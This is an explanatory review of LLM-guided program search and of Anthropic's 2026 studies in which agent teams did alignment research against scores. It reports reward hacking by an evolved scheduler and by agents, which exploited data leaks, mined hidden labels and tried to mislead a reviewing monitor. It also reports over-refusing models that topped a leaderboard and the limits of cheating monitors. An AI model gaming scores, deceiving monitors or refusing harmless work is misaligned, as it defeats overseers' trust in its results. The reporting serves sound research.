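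Before a check for missing transactions, AdaEvolve's result on transaction scheduling was 5.06 times that of independent sampling. The task has 300 transactions in three batches of 100, and the score is a million divided by one more than the total time they take. EvoX's best program had a total time of 227, for a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program had a total time of only 46, for a score of 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction from each batch and dropped the other 297. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 300 were scheduled.

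The researchers reran programs from both sides and counted only those that scheduled all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02 because its best program had left out about 45 transactions. EvoX's best programs had scheduled every transaction, so its ratio stayed at 1.04, and it moved from last place to first by a narrow margin.

Counting tokens would not have exposed the trick. The search found it early, using few tokens, so the ratio was 5.06 under either kind of budget. In the worst run, the trick spread until the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all versions of it. But only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with a program that dropped transactions, so a study with one or two runs per method would probably have missed the flaw.

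### How far the result reaches

The comparison favours sampling in one important way, as Oved and colleagues point out. With only 8,000 samples per task, they had to stop at 28 to 48 million tokens, by which point evolution had used about a fifth of its logged runs. Sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing, 1.4 per cent on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6 per cent on Cloudcast. Evolution was still improving, so they treat their margins as lower bounds. (One choice helps evolution: at every budget, they split the tokens among whatever number of runs worked best, which nobody would know in advance.)

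The result also depends on the model. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1 to 7 per cent on circle packing and by 17 to 26 per cent on the Heilbronn problem, much as before. With Google's gemini-2.5-flash, it led by more than 5 per cent in all nine pairings on the three computer-systems tasks, and by 30 per cent on average. On Cloudcast, where gpt-5-mini had shown little benefit, the lead was 53 to 59 per cent. The count of 12 out of 15 therefore applies to gpt-5-mini, and another model could give a very different one. A model's reputation may not help predict how much evolution helps, since general ability and skill at improving programs inside a loop are distinct, according to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026).

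Luck also affects which method looks better. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion study with the same methods and tasks, looked at how to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. On PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best when the budget was split into 4 runs of 196 proposals, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of the methods also depended on the number of runs. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve was ahead after one run each, but EvoX was ahead when each method could keep the best of forty runs. Papers in this field often report a single run per method, which is too few to tell which method is better.

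### Keeping only the best program

Independent sampling doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. A less drastic simplification is to keep only the best program so far instead of an archive. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested this method. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of the current program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as high. The method doesn't use islands, preserve different kinds of candidate or involve any training.

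With gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, the simpler method reached 2.635983085 for 26 circles in a square. That took 14 rounds, or 7,168 responses, and less than five hours on eight graphics processors. The best earlier published result, from ThetaEvolve, was lower by less than a hundred-millionth, so the two are practically tied, but the simpler method used no archive or training. On the Erdős problem, a different small model lowered the bound to 0.380898, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 but worse than TTT-Discover's 0.380876.

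Beck and colleagues also used the Erdős problem to test many of the usual additions. They tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar earlier ones, running separate subpopulations and showing the model the output of its code. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Updating the model's weights during the search raised the average score of its programs on circle packing but lowered the best score. The researchers ran each method only about three times and matched the methods by number of responses instead of tokens, so small differences in the results mean little.

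This seems to contradict the five-circle example, in which an archive with room for only one packing got stuck with a small circle in the corner. The likely explanation is that the model can replace the whole program in one edit, and the new program can run a numerical search. With 512 such edits per round, at least one may well produce a solution unlike the current one.

Building on the best program still helped on circle packing, where hill sampling clearly beat repeated edits of the original program. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, all the methods stalled at about 96 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program searched only numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. When the researchers removed that program, switched to gpt-oss-20b and described the known solution in the prompt, the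 score rose to 99 per cent. A sentence of expert knowledge may therefore have helped more than any change to the search, although the change of model could also explain the gain.

### Thirty harnesses compared

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. They took apart OpenEvolve and the tree search from TTT-Discover and rebuilt each in steps, which gave them 30 harnesses. They tested these with four open models on circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and the second autocorrelation inequality, using more than 3.1 million model responses. Their baseline repeatedly edits the best program so far, much like hill sampling. The study therefore tests whether complicated search beats simple search, and does not include independent sampling.

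The researchers ran the baseline 30 or 100 times for each combination of model and problem, and every other harness five times. They then simulated comparisons to estimate how often a harness's best score would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least 7 of the 12 combinations. The strongest harness, which edits the best program four times out of five and a random earlier program otherwise, did so in 91 per cent of the comparisons. The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, at 3 per cent.

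Even the 91 per cent is weak evidence, because one of thirty harnesses is likely to look good by luck. After correcting for the number of harnesses, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance was 0.68. The study shows that nobody should expect OpenEvolve's extra parts to help by default, but it does not show that all harnesses are equal, because five runs each could easily have missed a modest real advantage. Tree search helped most on the Heilbronn problem, and the only combination in which the full OpenEvolve recipe showed a gain was also on that problem.

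Gupta and colleagues found a better use for the variety. A run's score at the halfway point predicts its final rank fairly well (the correlation was above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations). They therefore simulated a policy that starts 12 runs with different harnesses and keeps the best 5 after a quarter of the run, the best 2 after half and the best 1 after three quarters. This adds up to (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × ¼ = 5 full runs. The policy's average score was 85.75 per cent, compared with 84.35 for five runs of the simple baseline and 82.49 for five runs of one randomly chosen harness.

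### Teaching an agent the scientific method

Other designers add structure to the model's reasoning instead of the archive. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent has to write down a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, test it and reconcile the result with the prediction. When it stalls, a second agent proposes a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The system wrote a program that separated real binding sites from shuffled DNA better than STREME, a standard tool. The program averaged 0.842 and STREME 0.803, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The program also ran 11 times as fast.

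Smith then tested whether the procedure was responsible for the results, using a plan registered in advance. Smith ran ten versions of the loop ten times each, most with parts of the procedure removed, and compared them with the best of 15 fresh agents that made one attempt each. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the fresh agents. The full procedure scored 0.794 after 15 attempts, against an expected 0.846 for the best fresh agent, and used 7 to 8 times as many tokens, mostly to reread its own notes. The agents in the loop did not seem to learn much from the predictions they had to make. Across the versions that required predictions, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time, and this did not improve during a run.

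A minimal loop scored highest, at 0.890. Its prompt contained only the problem, instructions for the evaluator, a baseline program and the last attempt. This loop beat fresh sampling on the score that guided the search, but not on a held-out test with 53 other data sets. On that test, the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best fresh attempt 0.876 and the best program from the minimal loop 0.874.

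Smith concludes that automated research of this kind is "sampling, selection, and remixing" of what the model learned in training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one problem and one model, GLM-4.7. Smith also picked each group's best program by its held-out score, and the best fresh attempt had only a middling score on the original test. The near-tie therefore shows what each method can produce, but a researcher who saw only the original test scores would probably have picked a different program.

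### The case for search

There is still a good case for search even if most of these results are accepted, because sampling eventually stops producing anything new, while a search can keep building on what it has found. On circle packing, evolution led by 4 per cent, with the independent samples stopping at about 2.54 when the record is 2.636. The last doubling of the samples added nothing, so there is little reason to think that another would have closed the gap. A 4 per cent gain may not justify the trouble for someone who only needs a decent program, but it is large for someone trying to set a record, since AlphaEvolve improved this one by less than 0.002.

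Search has an even larger lead on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that repeated edits can keep improving a good program for this problem. A single fresh answer would need all of those improvements at once to match the result. Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison ended, so its lead would probably have grown with more time.

In the studies so far, except for Smith's agents, the model only writes proposals, and a fixed rule decides what it sees. If that rule is poor, we can learn little from the results about what a better search could do. AgentDiscover, built by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, removes the rule and lets a *coding agent*, a model that can write and run code, direct the search.

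The agent works in a sandbox, where it can run experiments before submitting a candidate to a separate server for scoring. The server records every candidate in a graph database, with links to the idea it used and the earlier candidates it came from. The agent can query the database for the best candidate for each idea, which amounts to MAP-Elites, or for the ideas it has tried least. On Cloudcast, where every top candidate used some version of the same method, one agent queried for the best candidate that used a different method. On the Erdős problem, another searched for algorithms that had been recommended in several earlier sessions but never tried.

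When the agent stalls, or when its growing context makes each step take too much compute, it writes down a lesson and stops. A fresh agent then takes over with the same database and tools but none of its predecessor's reasoning. Restarting after more than five candidates without progress raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size. The database reduces the work needed to restart. In eight replayed sessions, agents that read the same history from ordinary files made 1.4 times as many model calls before their first submission as agents that used the database.

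The strongest evidence comes from comparisons in which every system used the same model, Claude Opus 5, and the same amount of money. One task was to make a program run in as few steps as possible on a simulated processor. With $25, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 steps, fewer than any of four rival systems reached with $118, and with $100 it reached 960. EvoX, the best rival, reached 1,098. In a second run, the figures were 1,010 and 1,139. On five past programming contests, at $120 to $200 each, AgentDiscover's programs would have beaten all the original human competitors in all five. CORAL, an earlier system in which agents also run the search, would have done so in three, OpenEvolve in one and EvoX in none. This suggests that much of the gain comes from letting an agent run the search, and that the database and restarts add to it.

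AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine tasks that the researchers repeated two or three times, and on five of them its worst run beat every rival's best. On another eleven tasks, it matched or beat four rivals and lowered the Erdős bound to 0.38077, but these results are harder to interpret because the limit was 100 submitted candidates, regardless of cost. An agent can run many experiments before it submits anything, so this limit has the same problem as counting proposals.

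These comparisons show that the harness can make a large difference with a strong model, although the results from the 30 harnesses might suggest otherwise. None of the comparisons includes independent sampling, so it is untested whether $100 of fresh samples from Claude Opus 5 would also lose to AgentDiscover. That seems likely on the processor task if sampling there does no better than EvoX.

### Which tasks reward search

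The best sign that search will help is that fresh samples have stopped improving well below a score that someone has reason to believe is possible. A researcher can easily check this by drawing a few hundred samples, doubling the number and seeing whether the best score rises. More samples may be the better choice if the score is still rising quickly, and neither method can help if it has already reached the maximum. Strong models may already reach the maximum on PRISM, since all five systems in Farahbakhsh and colleagues' comparison finished on 26.26 with Claude Opus 4.6.

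Search also needs improvements that can build on one another, and a score fine enough to reward each of them. The Heilbronn problem seems to have both. But Oved and colleagues inferred that it has a long path of improvements partly because search did well on it, so their explanation covers one task and hasn't yet been tested as a general rule. A short trial can supply the missing evidence if it includes several runs and gives sampling the same number of tokens as search.

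Building on working programs may also help when such programs are hard to write from scratch. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 1,612 of 8,000 independent samples for the Heilbronn problem were valid, compared with 5,988 for circle packing, where search helped much less. This is weak evidence at best, because the two problems differ in many other ways.

The value of a gain from search also depends on whether the score is the real goal. In circle packing, a higher valid score means a better packing, so even a small gain is real. In Smith's DNA task, the score was a proxy for performance on other data, and the minimal loop's lead over fresh sampling disappeared on the held-out test.

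## What happened when teams of agents did alignment research against a score?

In 2026 Anthropic ran two studies in which teams of agents worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Each candidate was a method for training a language model, and the evaluator measured how well the trained model did. The researchers also compared the agents with people, tracked how varied the agents' ideas were, tried the best methods on new tasks and larger models, and looked for cheating. (Anthropic was testing its own models, so it had an interest in good results, but both reports are open about what failed.)

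### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April study was about *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It compares three models, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes: a weak teacher trained on correct labels, a strong student trained on the teacher's labels, and a ceiling, which is the strong model trained on correct labels. The formula is

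PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and the ceiling model 80 per cent. A student that gets 65 per cent right has a PGR of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels consistently outperformed those weaker models. On standard language tasks, they recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap between the weaker models' performance and that of strong models trained on correct labels. They usually recovered only about 10 per cent when learning which chatbot responses people prefer.

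In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a version of this harder task, in which the student has to pick the better of two chat responses. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion. Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

### Nine agents and a shared forum

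The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, with tools for training models and working code for the older methods, but without the correct labels. To get a score, an agent sent its student's answers to a separate server, which returned the PGR. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a code store, and together these served as the archive.

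Agents followed no fixed rule for choosing which earlier result to build on. Wen and colleagues see this as an advantage over evolutionary search, which selects ideas only by their scores. If a training run fails because of one badly chosen setting, an evolutionary search may drop the whole idea, whereas an agent can read the log, correct the setting and try again. In early trials, the researchers prescribed a workflow from proposal to plan to code to full experiment. Agents did worse with it because it led them to run full experiments before checking their assumptions. Without it, they tended to run a small experiment first.

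After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, the student would be right 79.4 per cent of the time at a PGR of 0.97, compared with 64.6 per cent at the researchers' PGR of 0.23.

The comparison with humans is loose, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The 0.97 is also probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit as many times as they liked and learned a little about the test questions from every score. The test set was therefore no longer truly held out, and the results on other tasks are better evidence.

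### Giving each agent a different start

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine agents had the same tools but no directions.

The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. The agents in the other team quickly settled on similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still reached almost three times the human baseline, which puts its score a little below 0.7.

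To measure the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team at each moment,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents work in one family, the entropy is 0 bits. Three agents in each of three families give 1.58 bits, and nine agents in nine families give 3.17. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions and held up in the other. This is an example of search collapse, and vague directions seem to be a cheap remedy. But the researchers ran only one team of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference.

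### Correcting the teacher's labels

The published examples of the agents' methods have PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One that scored 0.78 works by estimating which of the teacher's labels are wrong.

The untrained strong model compares the two responses several times, with different wordings of the question and in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs of this kind, using the teacher's confidence, how consistent the strong model's preference is and whether the two models agree. It combines the two models' judgments with Bayes' rule and trains the student on the resulting probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. Two more rounds repeat the estimate using the newly trained student's predictions.

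Suppose the teacher chooses response A but is right on only 60 per cent of pairs like this one, and the strong model gives A a 20 per cent chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 27 per cent, so the student learns that B is probably better even though the teacher chose A.

### From chat to maths, code and Claude

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems and programming problems were correct. They retuned the settings but changed nothing else. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where its score was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on maths.

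The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. The label-correcting method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues think the strong model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. In the example, if the strong model had given A and B equal chances, the combined probability for A would have been 60 per cent, and the method would have kept the teacher's choice.

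The Decoder wrote in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production". That is harsh, given that it rests on one trial of one method, with only one way of asking the strong model for its preference. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but its score of 0.78 was well below the record of 0.97. Still, nobody has shown that any of the April methods helps a production model. Wen and colleagues think the agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with.

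### How the April agents cheated

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without learning anything useful from the teacher. Some found patterns in the data that gave away the answer. On maths problems, for example, the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. Others trained from many random starts and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring server to work out some of the hidden labels. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

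Running a program to check it is reward hacking here, though it is normally sensible, because the study was about learning from a weak teacher. Weak-to-strong supervision is meant for questions that nobody can check by running a test like that.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

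### Ten failures and a stricter harness

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader job under tighter rules in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in small open models of 2 to 7 billion weights. All ten already had public benchmarks, so the agents could work towards a score. The study did not cover research that is harder to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let errors through.

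Before each search, four agents surveyed the published literature and wrote a short recipe for every relevant method. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and submitted the model for scoring. The agent began the next round in a new session, with a file of notes on what it had tried.

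Agents also had to write a short paper on each method before training. The paper described the idea, data and settings, cited at least five earlier works and contained no results. The harness then locked the text, so an agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the score. Monitoring models checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules. The agents could not use benchmark questions as training data, and they could not write the training answers themselves or take them from a larger model. Without that last rule, they could have taught the small model to imitate Claude.

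The evaluator gave the small model three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each one, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The evaluator then combined the results from the n benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of their product, so an agent could not make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others. Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.40. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the average is still 0.53, but the geometric mean, and therefore the score, is zero.

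A further experiment shows why the agents needed several benchmarks. One team was scored on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also made gains that almost entirely failed to carry over.

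The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly weak because it couldn't distinguish a drop from noise unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and one method lowered the arithmetic score by 10 points. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* stated that the methods preserved general capability. The later version says "largely preserving", which fits the figures better.

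### What the methods achieved

The agents made progress on all ten failures, though the amount varied widely. The human column gives the best idea from the 28 researchers who took part, chosen without regard to the capability check. The researchers did not work on three of the failures.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
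| Reward hacking | exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | stating what the model knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | revealing personal information | 57% | – |
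| Power seeking | taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | making claims that a source does not support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

These scores come from the benchmarks that guided the search, but the gains also appeared on other tests. For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested the chosen one with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation. The chosen methods also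 worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether higher benchmark scores meant better audit results. On Petri's scale, where 10 is the worst behaviour, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Mid-ranked methods may therefore already achieve most of the real improvement, although the researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures.

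### Against 28 researchers

The 28 researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a training method, and they produced 30. Chen and colleagues implemented each method and used it to train the small model three times. The agents found a better method for all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

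Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents tried around 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Even if the agents' ideas had been no better on average, the best of 150 would probably have beaten a handful of first attempts. Some of the best method's score is also luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

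One published comparison makes the difference between the agents and the researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic reported that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. The agents' figure is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the researchers' figure is the average of all six of their ideas. The best human idea closed 68 per cent and was similar to the agents' winning method. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it, and they differed mainly in the refinements. The researchers might well have caught up if they had been able to refine theirs.

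The study's case for using agents is stronger on price. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At that price, a laboratory can afford to have agents try far more methods than people could, then have people improve the promising ones.

### Larger models and an unfinished Claude

In two further experiments, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 or 72 billion weights to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The researchers used Petri as the score because running 30 to 50 separate benchmarks would have taken too long. They also changed the formula, because a geometric mean over all ten harms would have been zero whenever one of them stayed the same. Instead, they took the geometric mean of the improvements, counting only the harms that improved, and multiplied it by the share of the ten that improved. The average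 Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger.

The highest scores came from models that refused too much. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the top submission scored 48.0, while the best one that the harness accepted scored 21.6. The top submission did better on nine of the ten harms, but it also refused harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 submissions that the harness rejected in that run. The least helpful models would have won if the researchers had not expected this problem and added a check for it in advance.

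In the experiment closest to real use, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve a stronger one, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. To limit the resources each round used, Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

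That is close, and it took very little data. Anthropic estimates that the approach is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Petri was the target in this experiment, whereas in the main one it was an independent test. The checkpoint had also already been trained on some alignment-related data, and Anthropic's full procedure has to cover much more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning. So the result shows that a slightly weaker model can fix known, measurable faults in its successor, but not that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the training.

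### What the agents tried

The agents mostly refined methods that were already popular in the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But the agents could switch methods when something else worked better. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they moved about halfway through from having the model imitate good answers to preference optimisation.

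To encourage originality, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audit, the resulting method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely improved on the untrained model.

They also repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the harness or some of the agents' options removed. After 150 methods, the full team had closed 23.3 per cent of the gap, compared with 17.1 per cent without the forum and leaderboard, 20.7 per cent with neither the internet nor the literature survey, and 29.4 per cent with the survey but no internet. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeats of the same set-up varied by more than these differences, so this is only weak evidence that sharing results and reading the literature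 help.

The type of training made a bigger difference. Agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers never closed more than 6 per cent of the gap, even when they could build their own examples. The best result rose to 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4 per cent with no restrictions. These results also come from one run of each kind on one failure, but the differences are much larger.

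### Cheating under closer watch

The August rules closed some of the April loopholes. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could no longer test answers on the server one at a time. After the runs, a monitoring model read the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent.

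In 26 of the 39 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Some attempts fit more than one of these categories. Only one attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

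The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal its plans to cheat. The same monitor could be much less useful for a model that hid its intentions.

### Do assigned directions help?

In April, a team with assigned directions did much better than one without. In August, Chen and colleagues gave teams ideas written by experienced researchers and found no benefit. The experiments were quite different, so the two results may not conflict.

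| | April | August, one idea per team | August, five ideas per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | weak-to-strong supervision on chat | seven alignment failures | jailbreaks |
| Starting point | a vague direction | a researcher's complete method | a researcher's complete method |
| Same for the whole team? | no | yes | no |
| Teams with and without directions | 1 and 1 | 30 and 30 | 7 and 7 |
| Effect on the score | faster and higher | no clear difference | no clear difference |

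The main August experiment gave all five agents in a team the same idea. It tested whether agents do better starting from a person's idea than from one they choose themselves, and they did not. This has little bearing on April's result, which was about sending agents in different directions.

The experiment with five different ideas comes closer. Those teams started out more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits against 1.5 for teams that shared an idea. But the difference was gone within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the search every type of team was near 0.4 bits, about what results when ten of eleven methods belong to one family and one to another. (Chen and colleagues measured entropy over eleven consecutive methods instead of across agents, so the figures are not comparable with April's.) Since the variety did not last, the experiment cannot show whether a team that stayed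 varied would have done better.

April's variety may have lasted longer partly because its directions were vague. An agent told to look inside the model can try many ideas and still follow its direction. An agent given one complete method can test it, see that another scores higher, and move on, which the August instructions explicitly allowed. The early trials in April fit this explanation. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much worse than with vague directions, partly because so many of the ideas were alike.

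The August teams may also have needed directions less. All of them, with or without a human idea, began by surveying the literature, a step Wen and colleagues do not describe for the April teams. And variety may matter less when one family of methods is clearly the best. Across the ten August searches, Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely a team explored and how well it did. On average, the teams reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of the search. That doesn't show that early variety caused the gains, because the easiest improvements usually come first.

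The August results deserve more weight in one respect, because they come from 7 or 30 teams of each kind, while April's come from one. The obvious next experiment is to give several August teams vague and different directions and compare them with teams that have none, but neither study tried this. Vague directions look worth trying because they take almost no effort to give, but the size of April's effect will remain uncertain until someone runs that experiment.

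Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Their experiment supports this only for the choice of a first idea. People chose the failures, picked and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules that kept overcautious models from winning. The teams that were not given a human idea read a survey of human research before they began, so even their starting points came largely from people.

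## How are ideas judged when no program can score them?

The agents in Anthropic's August study had benchmarks because people had already turned each kind of bad behaviour into tests that a program could run. Nobody has such a test for a question like why one type of DNA turns up in so many species of bacteria. Only experiments can show whether an answer is true, and they can take months, so a loop that works on such questions needs faster feedback between rounds.

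The simplest substitute is a rubric, a list of qualities on which a language model grades one idea at a time. A proposal might get 8 out of 10 for novelty, 6 for plausibility and 7 for how easily a laboratory could test it. Chen and colleagues used this kind of rating when they let agents train only methods that a judge model rated surprising. A rubric takes one model call per idea, but if forty ideas out of a hundred get a 7, the harness still has no way to choose which of them to develop.

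In a pairwise comparison, the judge must pick the better of two ideas, which separates ideas that a rubric would leave tied. But a hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, so a system usually compares only some of them and infers a ranking from the results. A reviewing agent looks for errors, searches the literature and returns written criticism, which gives the proposer more to work with than a number does.

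All of these judges work from what people have already written. A laboratory experiment can produce new evidence, but it costs so much more that it normally comes last, after these judges have rejected most of the ideas.

### Google's AI co-scientist

The best-documented system of this kind is Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist*. A scientist types in a research goal, with any constraints, such as the equipment available. The system turns this into a plan with criteria for a good answer, which by default include plausibility, novelty and testability. A supervisor agent then hands out work to six kinds of agent, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model:

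| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Generation | reads the literature, stages debates between imaginary experts and writes the first hypotheses |
| Reflection | reviews each hypothesis for errors and checks whether it is new |
| Ranking | runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs |
| Proximity | works out which hypotheses are similar |
| Evolution | combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses |
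| Meta-review | summarises what the reviews and debates have in common and writes an overview for the scientist |

Hypotheses that pass the early reviews face more demanding ones. The first review is a quick check, without a web search, to remove obviously flawed ideas. In later reviews, the reviewer searches the literature, or breaks the hypothesis into its assumptions and examines each separately. If an assumption is wrong, the reviewer has to decide whether the hypothesis depends on it, because the idea can be sound even if a detail of the proposed experiment is wrong.

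The harness adds the meta-review agent's summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round, which lets the system improve without any training. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of searching for a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The reviewing agent might notice in perhaps 90 per cent of its reviews that a proposed drug would not get from the blood into the brain. Once the summary mentions this problem, the agent should check for it in every later review.

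The evolution agent always writes a new hypothesis and leaves the original in place, so a supposed improvement still has to win its matches in the tournament. Scientists can also enter their own ideas, write reviews or redirect the system.

### How the tournament works

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

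E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

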